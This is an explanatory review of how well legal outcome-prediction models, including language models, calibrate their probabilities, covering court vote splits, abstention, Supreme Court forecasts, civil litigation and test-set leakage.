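The vote share can still be useful. A lawyer deciding whether to ask the Grand Chamber to rehear a case might well want to know whether the chamber is likely to be divided, but that is a separate forecast and needs its own test.

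Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that an even forecast could mean either that people will disagree or that the model has not learned enough to predict the label. They suggest using the classifier's probabilities to represent disagreement among people and a separate estimate for the risk that the model is wrong.

One way to separate the two is to predict a range of possible vote shares. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) does this for tweets that five readers had checked for arguments with an unstated premise, where the vote share is the fraction of readers who found one. The model predicts two numbers that together describe how likely each vote share is, and it classified the tweets about as well as an ordinary model trained on vote shares.

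For a seven-judge chamber, too, the same 50% probability of a violation can correspond to very different distributions of votes. If a model puts all its probability on each judge being equally likely to vote either way, there is a 55% chance of a 4–3 split and less than a 2% chance of a unanimous vote. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over every vote share from 0 to 1, the chance of each is 25%.

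### Which ruling counts as the outcome

A chamber ruling can be provisional, because the Grand Chamber can rehear the case and reach a different result. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) treated only Grand Chamber rulings as the truth and compared nine ways of labelling the chamber cases used for training. One kept the chamber's ruling, another used the average of the judges' votes, and a third counted a violation if any judge voted for one. They used 5,902 chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial.

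| Training labels | MCC on 871 chamber cases | MCC on 34 Grand Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber's ruling | 14.4 | −4.7 |
| Average of the judges' votes | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Grand Chamber cases only | 0.1 | 18.7 |

These Matthews correlation coefficients are on a scale where 100 is perfect, so all the models performed poorly. Averaging the votes made no difference on chamber cases, which fits the small effect Xu and colleagues found. The Grand Chamber results vary too much to rank the methods, with a standard deviation of about 20 in the last row. Steging and Zbiegień show that the choice of label changes a model's predictions, but they do not show which label is best. They also doubt that an "average expert" is meaningful, since the average hides who disagreed with whom.

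### Disagreement among lawyers who label texts

Disagreement also matters when lawyers create the labels. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, had legal experts judge whether a passage from a French court decision applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two experts labelled 1,015 passages and agreed on two-thirds of them, and another expert settled the rest. The best combination of models had an F1 of 0.70. Two-thirds of its false positives were on the disputed passages, and the false positives of all ten models in the study were concentrated there.

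Disputed passages would account for most false positives even if the model made them at random. The third expert answered "no" for 93% of the disputed passages, and these passages make up 56% of all those labelled "no", so 56% of random false positives would fall on them. The actual share was two-thirds, which means that a passage with a disputed "no" was about 1.6 times as likely to be a false positive as one with an undisputed "no".

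*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading students' work, reports a similar pattern outside law. Claude Haiku's ECE was 0.051 where the human graders agreed and 0.209 where they split 2–1. A model that predicted the 2–1 split perfectly would have an ECE of 0.33, so the higher figure does not prove that the model's confidence was at fault.

### Letting a classifier abstain

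A law firm could also use a classifier only for the cases it is confident about. In selective prediction, the model makes a prediction when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it predicts, and risk is the error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually increases risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

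In the tribunal example, model A is 90% confident that weak claims will fail and 70% confident that strong claims will succeed. If it answers only the weak claims, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 10%. If it answers every claim, its risk is 20%. Model B is 99% confident in every answer, so a threshold can't separate its safer answers from the others, and its risk is 20% at any coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.13 for model A and 0.20 for model B, although their F1 is the same.

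Santosh and colleagues tested all 80 combinations of five pre-trained models, four training methods and four confidence measures on each of three tasks: predicting the alleged articles, the violated articles, and the violated articles given the alleged ones. They treated each of 14 articles as a separate yes-or-no question.

The area under the curve depends partly on the model's accuracy, so the researchers also report a refinement score. This is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

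### Dropout and model size

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The other three use Monte Carlo dropout, the repeated sampling method on which BayesJudge builds, with ten runs per case. One of them, BALD, bases confidence on how much the ten runs disagree. BALD had a better refinement score than the plain probability in all 60 combinations of task, model and training method, but the ten runs require more computation.

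Santosh and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more accurate but overconfident on the two harder tasks, which involve predicting violations. Their detailed results show that this depends on the measure of confidence. The table gives refinement scores for two sizes of LexLM, a model trained on legal texts from several countries:

| Task | Confidence measure | Base model | Large model |
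|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged articles | Plain probability | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| Alleged articles | BALD | 0.129 | 0.120 |
| Violations, allegations known | Plain probability | 0.134 | 0.162 |
| Violations, allegations known | BALD | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| Violations from facts alone | Plain probability | 0.131 | 0.186 |
| Violations from facts alone | BALD | 0.088 | 0.078 |

The larger model is worse than the smaller one at ranking its answers on both violation tasks when using the plain probability, but slightly better when using BALD. The larger model therefore seems to contain the information needed to identify its doubtful answers, but a single run does not reveal it.

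### Training for better confidence

Three of the training methods add something to the usual loss. The first penalises wrong answers that have higher confidence than correct ones. Santosh and colleagues recommend it and report that it improved every selective score on all three tasks. In their detailed tables, however, refinement averaged over the five models improved on the two violation tasks when confidence came from dropout, but not on alleged articles. With the plain probability, it got slightly worse on all three tasks.

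The second method adds ECE itself to the loss, which worsened both refinement and F1. The average refinement score with the plain probability rose from 0.148 to 0.199 on violations from facts alone, and it also rose on the other two tasks. Average F1 fell a little on all three. The researchers think this happened because a small change in a probability can move a case from one ECE bin to another, which makes the loss jump and so makes it hard to train on.

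The third method, Gambler's loss, adds an "abstain" option during training and rewards the model for choosing it on hard cases. F1 stayed about the same, but the decisions about when to abstain got worse. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly finds that the apparent benefit of training a model to abstain comes mostly from better answers, not from better choices about when to answer.

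### Good abstention without good calibration

The area under the curve and the refinement score depend only on the order of the confidences, so neither measures calibration, although Santosh and colleagues often describe these results as better or worse calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that any transformation of the confidences that preserves their order leaves accuracy on the selected cases unchanged.

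Multiplying model A's raw scores by four worsens its calibration but does not change its risk-coverage curve. Its forecasts become 97% for strong claims and about 0.02% for weak ones, which raises its ECE from 0 to 0.18. The curve stays the same because the model is still more confident about weak claims than strong ones. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every claim a 60% chance of failing, so using its confidence to decide when to abstain would be no better than abstaining at random.

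Temperature scaling a yes-or-no classifier also preserves the order of cases by confidence. The scaled Legal-BERT of Xu and colleagues has a much lower ECE than the original, but it would therefore abstain on the same cases if it had to answer the same number. Recalibration that also shifts the forecasts towards one outcome can change the order. For example, Platt scaling turns model B into model A and makes abstention useful.

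Training with an extra ECE loss gave poor results, but Santosh and colleagues do not report the ECE of their models, so the loss may have improved calibration while worsening the ranking of answers by confidence. This is quite possible, because a model can reach an ECE of 0 by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which removes the ranking altogether.

Calibration matters for choosing the confidence threshold above which a model decides a case without review. Saka calculates this threshold from the costs. If a review costs £500 and an uncaught error costs £5,000, the model should decide alone only when the chance of error is at most 10%, which for a calibrated model means a confidence of at least 90%. If the model is miscalibrated, a firm cannot calculate the threshold from the costs, but it can still find a good one by checking past cases.

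### Abstention by newer models

Saka's human rights cases come from LexGLUE and a related dataset, so the 2026 study tests newer language models on the same kind of data. The direct forecasts on 200 balanced cases had an ECE of 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. With so few cases, some of this measured error comes from the upward bias of ECE, which can average as much as 0.09 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

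The study uses conformal prediction to determine when the model should abstain. The method first uses cases with known outcomes to measure how low a probability the model sometimes gives the true outcome. For a new case, it then lists every plausible outcome. If the list has only one outcome, the model decides the case, and otherwise a lawyer does. With a 90% target, the list should include the true outcome for at least 90% of cases.

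At a 90% target, the share of the model's decisions that are correct can be below 90%, because a list with both outcomes is always right and all the errors fall on the cases that the model decides. Opus, used directly, decided 51% of the cases at this target and got 7.3% of all cases wrong, so its error rate on the cases it decided was about 14%.

The main result comes from a larger test on 1,000 cases, 89.8% of which were violations. Saka adjusted the threshold for each outcome separately so that the model would decide as many cases as possible without falling below a chosen accuracy.

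| System, with a 95% accuracy target | Share of cases decided | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong decisions, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| After adjustment | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% |

The adjusted system is clearly more reliable, but always answering "violation" would be right on 89.8% of the cases, compared with 85.9% for the unadjusted system. The forecasts in this test also came from a word-counting model, because the language models scored only the 200 balanced cases. The best Brier score on the full set, 0.111, is worse than the 0.092 from always forecasting the base rate.

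The guarantee is weakest for the rarer outcome, a finding of no violation. The error rate for these cases exceeded the permitted level in 46% of the trials, and Saka acknowledges that a reliable guarantee would need more such cases. These errors would especially concern a firm representing applicants, since they would lead it to take on losing cases.

Language models' results on old cases also need to be interpreted with caution. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found in early experiments that models had memorised cases of the European Court of Human Rights, especially widely discussed ones. Saka told the models to reason from the facts alone but could not rule out that they recognised some of the cases. If a model is confident because it remembers a ruling, its confidence would look like good judgment on this test but would not help an applicant with a new case.

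## Forecasts of undecided cases and the stated confidence of language models

The fairest test of a model's probabilities is to have it forecast undecided cases, because their outcomes cannot be in its training data. Researchers most often use US Supreme Court cases, since the briefs and argument transcripts are public, the same nine justices hear nearly every case, and the Court usually either reverses or affirms.

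### A model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, on the Court's cases from the terms that began in 2010 through 2023. Other language models first condensed each case's lower court decision, briefs and argument transcript into a structured summary that includes how often each justice questioned each side. The fine-tuned model uses this summary to compute the probability that a particular justice will vote to reverse. Its input ends with the oral argument and contains no press commentary.

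The test cases come from the term that began in October 2024. Stiglitz also ran two older statistical models on them and compared the results with those of FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players predict the justices' votes.

| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| A statistical model from 2017 | 68% | 75% |
| A statistical model from 2004 | 68% | 72% |
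| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS players, combined | 81% | 76% |

Always predicting reversal does well because the Court chooses its own cases and seldom takes one just to affirm the decision below. The older models barely improve on this baseline.

The percentages for cases come from only 56 test cases, of which the Court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. The new model predicted 46 correctly, the crowd 43 and "always reverse" 41. The model's whole lead over "always reverse" comes from the nine cases where it predicted "affirm", seven of them correctly. Nine coin tosses produce seven or more heads about 9% of the time, so results from one term cannot rule out luck.

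The model's F1 is also lower on affirmances. For votes, it is 0.81 on "reverse" and 0.63 on "affirm". The macro-F1 is 0.72, compared with 0.40 for always answering "reverse". For cases, F1 is 0.89 on "reverse" but 0.58 on "affirm", because the model correctly predicted only seven of the 15 affirmances.

The crowd predicted more votes correctly than the model but fewer case outcomes. This is possible because one vote can decide a case. If a forecaster expects a 5–4 reversal and one justice in the expected majority votes the other way, the forecaster gets eight of nine votes right but the outcome wrong. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) treats votes and winners as separate targets for this reason. The crowd also had an advantage on votes because players could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before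 the ruling.

The timing of a forecast can greatly affect its accuracy. When Stiglitz retrained the model without the argument transcripts, its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The case figure is just below the accuracy of always predicting reversal, so the model's labels would not have helped a client who needed advice before the argument.

### Labels and probabilities that lean in opposite directions

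Stiglitz notes that earlier work on predicting the Court's votes did not report calibration, and gives both a Brier score and an ECE. The base-rate scores and the skill scores in this table follow from the published counts:

| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 328 of 501 | 41 of 56 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Always the base rate | 0.226 | 0.196 |
| Brier skill score | 0.25 | 0.18 |
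| ECE | 0.058 (ten bins) | 0.09 (three bins) |

The paper compares the model's score of 0.17 with the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by giving every vote a 100% chance of reversal. The model's score is about half that, but nobody who knew the base rate would forecast 100%. Compared with the fairer reference of 0.226, the model's score is about a quarter lower.

Stiglitz takes the slightly lower Brier score on cases as a sign that the probabilities fit cases somewhat better than votes. But the skill score is lower for cases, because the split between reversals and other outcomes is more lopsided among cases than among votes. The reference Brier score is therefore 0.03 lower for cases, while the model's is only 0.01 lower.

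The ECE of 0.058 for votes is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because with about 500 votes in ten bins even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance. If miscalibration is that small, nearly all of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one is due to limited resolution, and recalibration could improve the score only slightly.

Stiglitz observes that the model predicts "reverse" too often. This is true of its labels, since it labelled 47 of the 56 cases (84%) reversals, while the Court reversed in 73%. But its average predicted chance of reversal was about 65%, which is 8 points too low. The labels and probabilities err in opposite directions because most of the forecasts lie between 50% and 80%, and a threshold of 0.5 turns all of those into "reverse".

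This tilt accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.09 on cases. It also fits the paper's finding that the model was right in every case where its confidence was 75% or more. The paper describes forecasts spread around 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put about 14 cases above 75%, with an average confidence of about 84%. A calibrated model would have got about two of them wrong. The model may therefore be a little underconfident, but with only 56 cases, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more between the average forecast and the reversal rate about one time in six.

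The chance that the Court reverses depends on each justice's chance of voting to reverse and on how closely the justices' votes move together. Suppose that each of the nine justices has a 65% chance of voting to reverse. The chance of a majority for reversal is 83% if they vote independently and 65% if they always vote together. Stiglitz uses validation cases to estimate how closely the votes move together, then simulates each case 10,000 times and counts the reversals. A mistake in that estimate would make the case probabilities wrong even if every vote probability were right.

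The paper also uses the probabilities to test a theory of litigation by the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that the cases that reach a court tend to be close to even because parties settle the clear ones. Stiglitz finds few forecasts near 0% or 100% and concludes that the theory largely holds. Calibration alone cannot support that conclusion. A forecaster that ignored the briefs and gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would be calibrated on this term, and none of its forecasts would be near 0% or 100%. The conclusion depends on the model's resolution, which is modest.

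### General-purpose models on the 2025 term

Stillwell and Harrington used four existing general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, rather than training their own, to predict every argued merits case of the term that began in October 2025. The developers had released all four before the first argument of that term, so none could have learned the rulings in training. All four now have successors.

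The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington attribute much of the accuracy on individual justices to the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than to any analysis of the cases. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

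A model can score well by predicting the same ideological split in every case. Suppose it always predicts 6–3, and the Court rules unanimously for the side that the six favour. The model gets six of the nine votes right, and the winner too. Accuracy on votes should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses only how each justice usually votes. In a study of the 56 signed decisions and 495 votes of the same term, Feldman compared methods including ideological scores for the justices and a rule of always choosing the petitioner.

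The bias towards 6–3 splits also appeared in an informal test on the previous term, described in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. The writer gave a popular language model the briefs in each case, and it predicted a unanimous ruling in 21% of cases and a 6–3 split in 42%. In fact 42% were unanimous, and Stiglitz counts only nine cases decided 6–3. A model that had learned about the Court mainly from news coverage would be likely to make this mistake, because unanimous rulings on technical questions get little attention, but neither test establishes the cause.

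A single correct forecast proves little, as *Chatrie v. United States*, a case from the 2025 term, shows. The question was whether police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's phone-location records from a technology company. Feldman recalls that after the argument the press expected the government to do well. Three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, forecast the outcome from the case materials in an experiment published in the National Law Review before the ruling. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court then ruled 6–3 that there had been a search.

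The tools did better than the reporters, but the rule "always reverse" gave the same forecasts. The tools' answers also contain no probability. A forecast of "5–4" describes how the justices will divide, and it could come from a model that is 55% sure of the winner or one that is 95% sure.

### Crowds and markets

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al.) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the Supreme Court term that began in 2002. The model used six simple inputs, such as the lower court and the type of petitioner, and ignored the specific law and facts of each case. It predicted 75% of the cases correctly, compared with 59% for the experts. The model did better largely because the experts found it hard to predict the votes of the moderate justices at the centre of the Court. Combining the experts' predictions on each case by vote raised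 their accuracy to 66%.

Later crowds did better. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), a post by the law professor who started FantasySCOTUS in 2009, reports that its best players predict up to 85% of cases correctly. Luck can inflate that figure, because it describes players chosen for their results. If each of a thousand players had a 73% chance of being right on each of 56 cases, independently, about 20 of them would reach 85% by luck. The crowd as a whole is a fairer measure. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, drew on more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 participants.

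FantasySCOTUS players pick votes and do not give probabilities. The share of players who pick "reverse" cannot be used as a probability of reversal, for the same reason that a 4–3 vote does not mean a 57% chance. If every player thought reversal was 60% likely, all of them would pick it.

Prediction markets produce probabilities. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents implies a chance of about 25%. The largest legal market up to early 2026, with more than $10 million staked, was on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the challenge to the president's tariffs. The implied chance that the government would win was 40% on the morning of the argument, fell to 18% during the hearing and then settled at around 25%. The Court ruled against the government in February 2026.

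The squared error was 0.16 for the price before the argument and 0.06 for the price after it, so the argument improved the forecast. But one result cannot show that 25% was the right price, since 5% would have scored better and 45% would also have been on the right side. To check calibration, a researcher would need to count how often the event happened across many legal markets priced near 25%. Yang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for general events, but too few Supreme Court cases attract large sums to do the same for them.

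By mid-2025, language models forecast general questions about as well as ordinary crowds did. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models' Brier scores appeared better than the crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with The Economist, set up a similar contest between people and language models on prominent cases of the 2025 term. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so the contest compares forecasters' probabilities as well as the outcomes they pick.

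### Three outcomes in ordinary lawsuits

Most lawsuits never reach the Supreme Court, and many end without a judgment. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* covers 102,721 cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Its model forecasts whether the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. The model is a set of decision trees with 98 inputs. The most informative inputs are the results of the earlier cases whose documents most resemble those of the current case.

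On later cases, 61% of the forecasts were correct, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". Macro-F1 was 0.58, with 0.68 for settlements and 0.53 each for wins and losses. The model rarely predicted a win. When it did, it was right for 77% of the filings, but it identified only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs won.

The researchers chose the model's settings by macro-F1 so that the most common outcome would not dominate. This probably did not make the probabilities much worse, because they compared only eight similar settings and trained each version to minimise log loss, a proper scoring rule. The choice of metric matters more when comparing different types of model. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had a higher macro-F1 than the main model (0.597 against 0.574) and a higher accuracy (62.7% against 61.1%). The paper's main results depend on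 the probabilities, but without a Brier score or log loss for each model, a reader cannot tell which gives better ones.

The study measures how uncertain each case is by the entropy of the forecast, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 1, and 1.10 when it gives each of the three outcomes one third. Among cases of similar length, forecasts don't become more certain as filings accumulate, and average entropy stays between about 0.82 and 0.84 from beginning to end. The measure depends on the model's calibration, because an overconfident model would have lower entropy on every case and make the law look more predictable than it is.

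The evidence on calibration is partial but encouraging. When the model predicted a win with a probability above 90%, it was right for 97% of filings, and when it predicted a loss with a probability above 90%, it was right for 95%. Together these forecasts cover about one filing in twenty. The paper also plots the share of plaintiff wins against the predicted probability of a win, which amounts to a reliability diagram for one of the three outcomes. It reports neither an ECE nor a Brier score. A baseline that always forecasts the overall shares of the outcomes (44% losses, 22% wins and 34% settlements) would score 0.64 on Brier's original scale if the test cases had the same mix.

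Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of a loss can overstate the chance that the plaintiff gets nothing. Many parties settle privately and then ask the court to dismiss the case, and the study counts such a dismissal as a loss for the plaintiff unless the record mentions a settlement. It found settlements in 34% of cases, whereas earlier research estimated about two-thirds in two federal districts. Some plaintiffs counted as losing therefore received money. A plaintiff who reads a 92% chance of losing as a 92% chance of getting nothing could accept far too low a settlement.

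The probabilities may also fail to transfer between courts. When the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell to 54%. They report no calibration results for that test, but a model becomes overconfident if its accuracy drops while its confidence stays the same.

### Confidence stated in words

The models in the civil study and in Stiglitz's work compute probabilities as part of the prediction, whereas a chatbot's user normally has to ask for a probability.

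Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this in a pilot on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions that Zheng and colleagues built from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (its holding) blanked out, and the model must pick the missing holding from five candidates. The task tests reading and legal knowledge, not forecasting, but every question has a known answer, so the model's confidence is easy to check.

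The harder version of the test has a sixth option, which states that none of the holdings applies. For 31% of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the sixth option became correct. A lawyer faces the same situation when a search returns several plausible cases but none supports the point.

For the pilot, GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When none of the holdings offered was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. Two decision models had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions. Decision models are a new kind of system, built on a language model, that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

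A model that was about 91% confident on average and right 62% of the time, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy in the full study, would get an ECE of 0.29. If the pilot was similar, the model was about as confident on the questions with no correct holding as on the others. Saka's cost rule lets a model decide without review at 90% confidence, so a wrong pick with the average confidence of 0.91 would go unchecked.

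The stated confidences were far too high, but they had some value for ranking the answers. When Demir discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90, wrong picks fell to about the level that a check by a decision model achieved. Finding that cut-off, however, takes a set of questions with known answers, which a lawyer who types a single question into a chatbot doesn't have.

In the main study, which covered all 5,314 test questions, six general-purpose models gave only an answer, because they don't normally state a confidence. When no holding was correct, they picked one in 38% to 86% of cases. Jev, the most cautious decision model, picked one in 30% of such cases, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the questions that had a correct holding.

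Accuracy conceals this kind of difference, and macro-F1 was within 0.002 of accuracy for every model on the standard version of the test. Two decision models illustrate the problem on the harder version:

| | d1-ultra | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| Picked a holding when none was correct | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Declined when a correct one was present | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC of the "none" probability | 0.856 | 0.887 |

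The models are almost equally accurate, but over the whole test pplx-decider would send a lawyer about 300 more wrong citations (roughly 1,360 against 1,060). The last row shows, however, that the probability pplx-decider gives to "none" separates the two kinds of question better overall. A firm could therefore make it more cautious by lowering the probability at which it declines, which is not possible with a model that returns only an answer.

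Probabilities read directly from a language model can also be badly calibrated. Demir also took the probabilities that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave to the letters of the options, and found an ECE of 0.504, much worse than that of GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence. Further training on 10,000 questions with their correct answers reduced the ECE to 0.023, and training on Jev's probabilities instead of the answers reduced it to 0.025. Despite their similar calibration, one trained version was right on 74.9% of the questions and the other on 63.8%.

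### Memorised cases and testing by date

CaseHOLD consists of published opinions older than the models, so a model might recognise a case instead of working from the passage. Demir tested this on 406 questions. Given only the citation of the earlier case, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Yet replacing every case name and citation in the passage with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. Demir concludes that the models have learned the cases but do not depend on this to answer, and adds that such tests can't show whether the passages were in a model's training data.

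Knowing the case is a legitimate advantage when a language model answers a question about existing law, as it is for a lawyer, but it defeats the purpose of a forecast. Changing the names would not help much, because the facts of a prominent case, such as a challenge to a president's tariffs, are enough to identify it.

Remembering the outcomes of test cases also makes a model's calibration look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 old cases. The model remembers the outcomes of 50 and answers those correctly with 99% confidence. On the other 50, it is 80% confident and right 60% of the time.

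| | Remembered cases | Other cases | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

On new cases the model would have a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%, despite its respectable 0.14 on the whole test. Its ECE would also nearly double. High confidence would be an excellent guide to which answers are right on this test, but would not help on new cases.

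The remedy is to test a system only on decisions made after the training data of every model in it end. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the term on which Stiglitz tested it, but frontier language models wrote the case summaries that it received. If any of those models had been trained on text from after the rulings, its summaries could have leaned towards the actual results. Using summarising models no newer than the forecasting model would remove this possibility.

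Inputs can also leak information from the future. The 2017 statistical model originally used information about when the Court announced each decision, which nobody has at the time of argument. When Stiglitz removed such inputs, the model's accuracy on cases fell from 75% to 73%, the same accuracy as always predicting "reverse". Splitting cases randomly into training and test sets causes a subtler leak. Cases from the same term share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices, so a model trained on half of a term has learned something about the other half.

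*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* puts the earliest-filed cases in the training set and the latest-filed in the test set, and compares each lawsuit only with cases resolved before it began. However, some training cases may still have been pending when the first test cases were filed, so a real forecaster would not yet have known their outcomes. The effect is probably small, but splitting by the date each training case ended would avoid it.

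Stiglitz mentions a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which prompted language models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the cases from the 2023 term, slightly below the crowd. The Court had finished that term by the summer of 2024, so any model with later training data may have already seen the outcomes.

Publishing a forecast before the ruling proves that it came first, as the experiment on *Chatrie* did for one case. Stiglitz has been posting live forecasts for the 2025 term. But at 56 cases a term, the Supreme Court would take about nine years to supply 500, and with fewer than that Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect only large calibration errors. Ordinary civil courts could supply 500 much sooner, since the civil litigation test set alone contains 20,545 cases.

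## The argument for reporting calibration with F1

The case for publishing a calibration measure next to F1 rests on four premises:

1. People who use legal predictions act on the probability, not only on the label.
2. Accuracy and F1 cannot reveal a wrong probability.
3. Wrong probabilities do harm in law.
4. Researchers can measure calibration well enough on legal test sets.

If all four hold, a researcher who publishes only F1 leaves out something that users need and that the test data could have supplied.

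### People act on the probability

The best evidence that litigants respond to forecasts comes from Mexico City's labour court, which receives more than 35,000 filings a year and resolves fewer than 30,000. Most claimants are workers who say their employer dismissed them without the severance pay the law requires. For *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave the parties in live cases a personalised prediction of the outcome. Settlement rates nearly doubled and the average case became shorter. They write on VoxDev that the prediction came on one sheet of paper, with statistics from 5,000 earlier filings, and that one aim was to reduce overconfidence.

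The abstract of *Information and Bargaining through Agents* also reports that the effect appeared only when the worker was there to receive the information. Private lawyers may not have wanted to settle, or may not have passed the forecast on, in which case even a well-calibrated probability would have been of little use to the client.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a probability, because nobody received a bare "you will probably lose". The better argument for the premise is that a settlement offer is a sum of money, and a label is enough to value a claim only if the prediction is nearly certain. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, an economic model of litigants who can buy predictions, considers that extreme case. A party who buys a prediction discloses it if it is favourable, so the other side can infer from silence that it was not. Buying a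 prediction would therefore reveal the likely result to both sides, and they settle without buying one. Real forecasts are much less decisive. Most of the Supreme Court forecasts in Stiglitz's study lie between 50% and 80%, a range over which the expected value of a £100,000 claim changes by £30,000.

Flores and colleagues also assume, when they derive the Brier score from regret, that the decision-maker treats the model's output as the true chance of the event. They present this as an assumption about behaviour and do not test it.

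Some systems only sort or flag documents, and their users never see a probability. For example, a court registry might use a classifier to separate contract claims from inheritance claims. Its users need to know how often it puts a claim in the wrong pile, which precision, recall and F1 measure. The premise is therefore false for sorting tools, but it holds where someone prices a claim, decides whether to sue, or lets the software decide only when its confidence is high.

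Reporting calibration probably matters most for people without lawyers. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* describes a state in which about six rural counties have no resident attorney and eighteen have only one or two. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether prediction tools could fill the gap. A claimant in one of those counties who sees a 99% forecast might have no lawyer to tell them that it looks too high.

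### Accuracy and F1 cannot reveal a wrong probability

At a single threshold this premise follows from arithmetic, as the tie between models A and B shows, but it weakens when more than one threshold is used. If a model is calibrated, at least a share t of the cases to which it gives a probability of t or more should turn out positive, so its precision at threshold t should not fall below t except by chance. At a threshold of 0.90, model B still labels the 50 strong claims successes, and its precision of 0.70 is 20 points too low. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, this check detects miscalibration only if precision is below 0.5.

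Two other checks don't require bins. Average confidence should match accuracy, and the average forecast should match the base rate. Model B fails both. Its average confidence is 99% but its accuracy is 80%, and its average forecast is 50% but the base rate is 40%. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong about particular groups of cases, so they don't replace a reliability diagram.

F1 is still worth reporting because the Brier score does not measure how many good claims a funder would reject with a 50% cut-off. Reporting both takes little extra work, since developers usually train a classifier by minimising log loss and so already have its probabilities. Flores and colleagues note that developers then often go back to fixed-threshold scores to pick the final model. They have released a Python package, briertools, that calculates alternatives to those scores.

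### Wrong probabilities do harm

Overconfident forecasts can make a claimant refuse a good settlement offer, and they can also distort the decision to sue. Suppose each of the tribunal's claims pays £100,000 if it succeeds and costs £5,000 to bring, win or lose. A weak claim has a 10% chance of success, so it is worth £10,000 on average and the claimant should sue. Model B gives it a 1% chance, which makes it look worth only £1,000. If all 50 claimants with weak claims follow model B and don't sue, they save £250,000 in costs but give up £500,000 in awards.

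There is little evidence that deployed legal classifiers have done this to real people. The Mexican experiment shows that forecasts change what litigants do, so wrong forecasts presumably would too, but the researchers did not set out to give anyone a wrong one. The University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk by the law professor Anthony Niblett, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, calls the effect of judges' use of AI on outcomes in civil disputes "underexplored". Studies of legal classifiers mostly score them on past cases and do not follow the people who use them.

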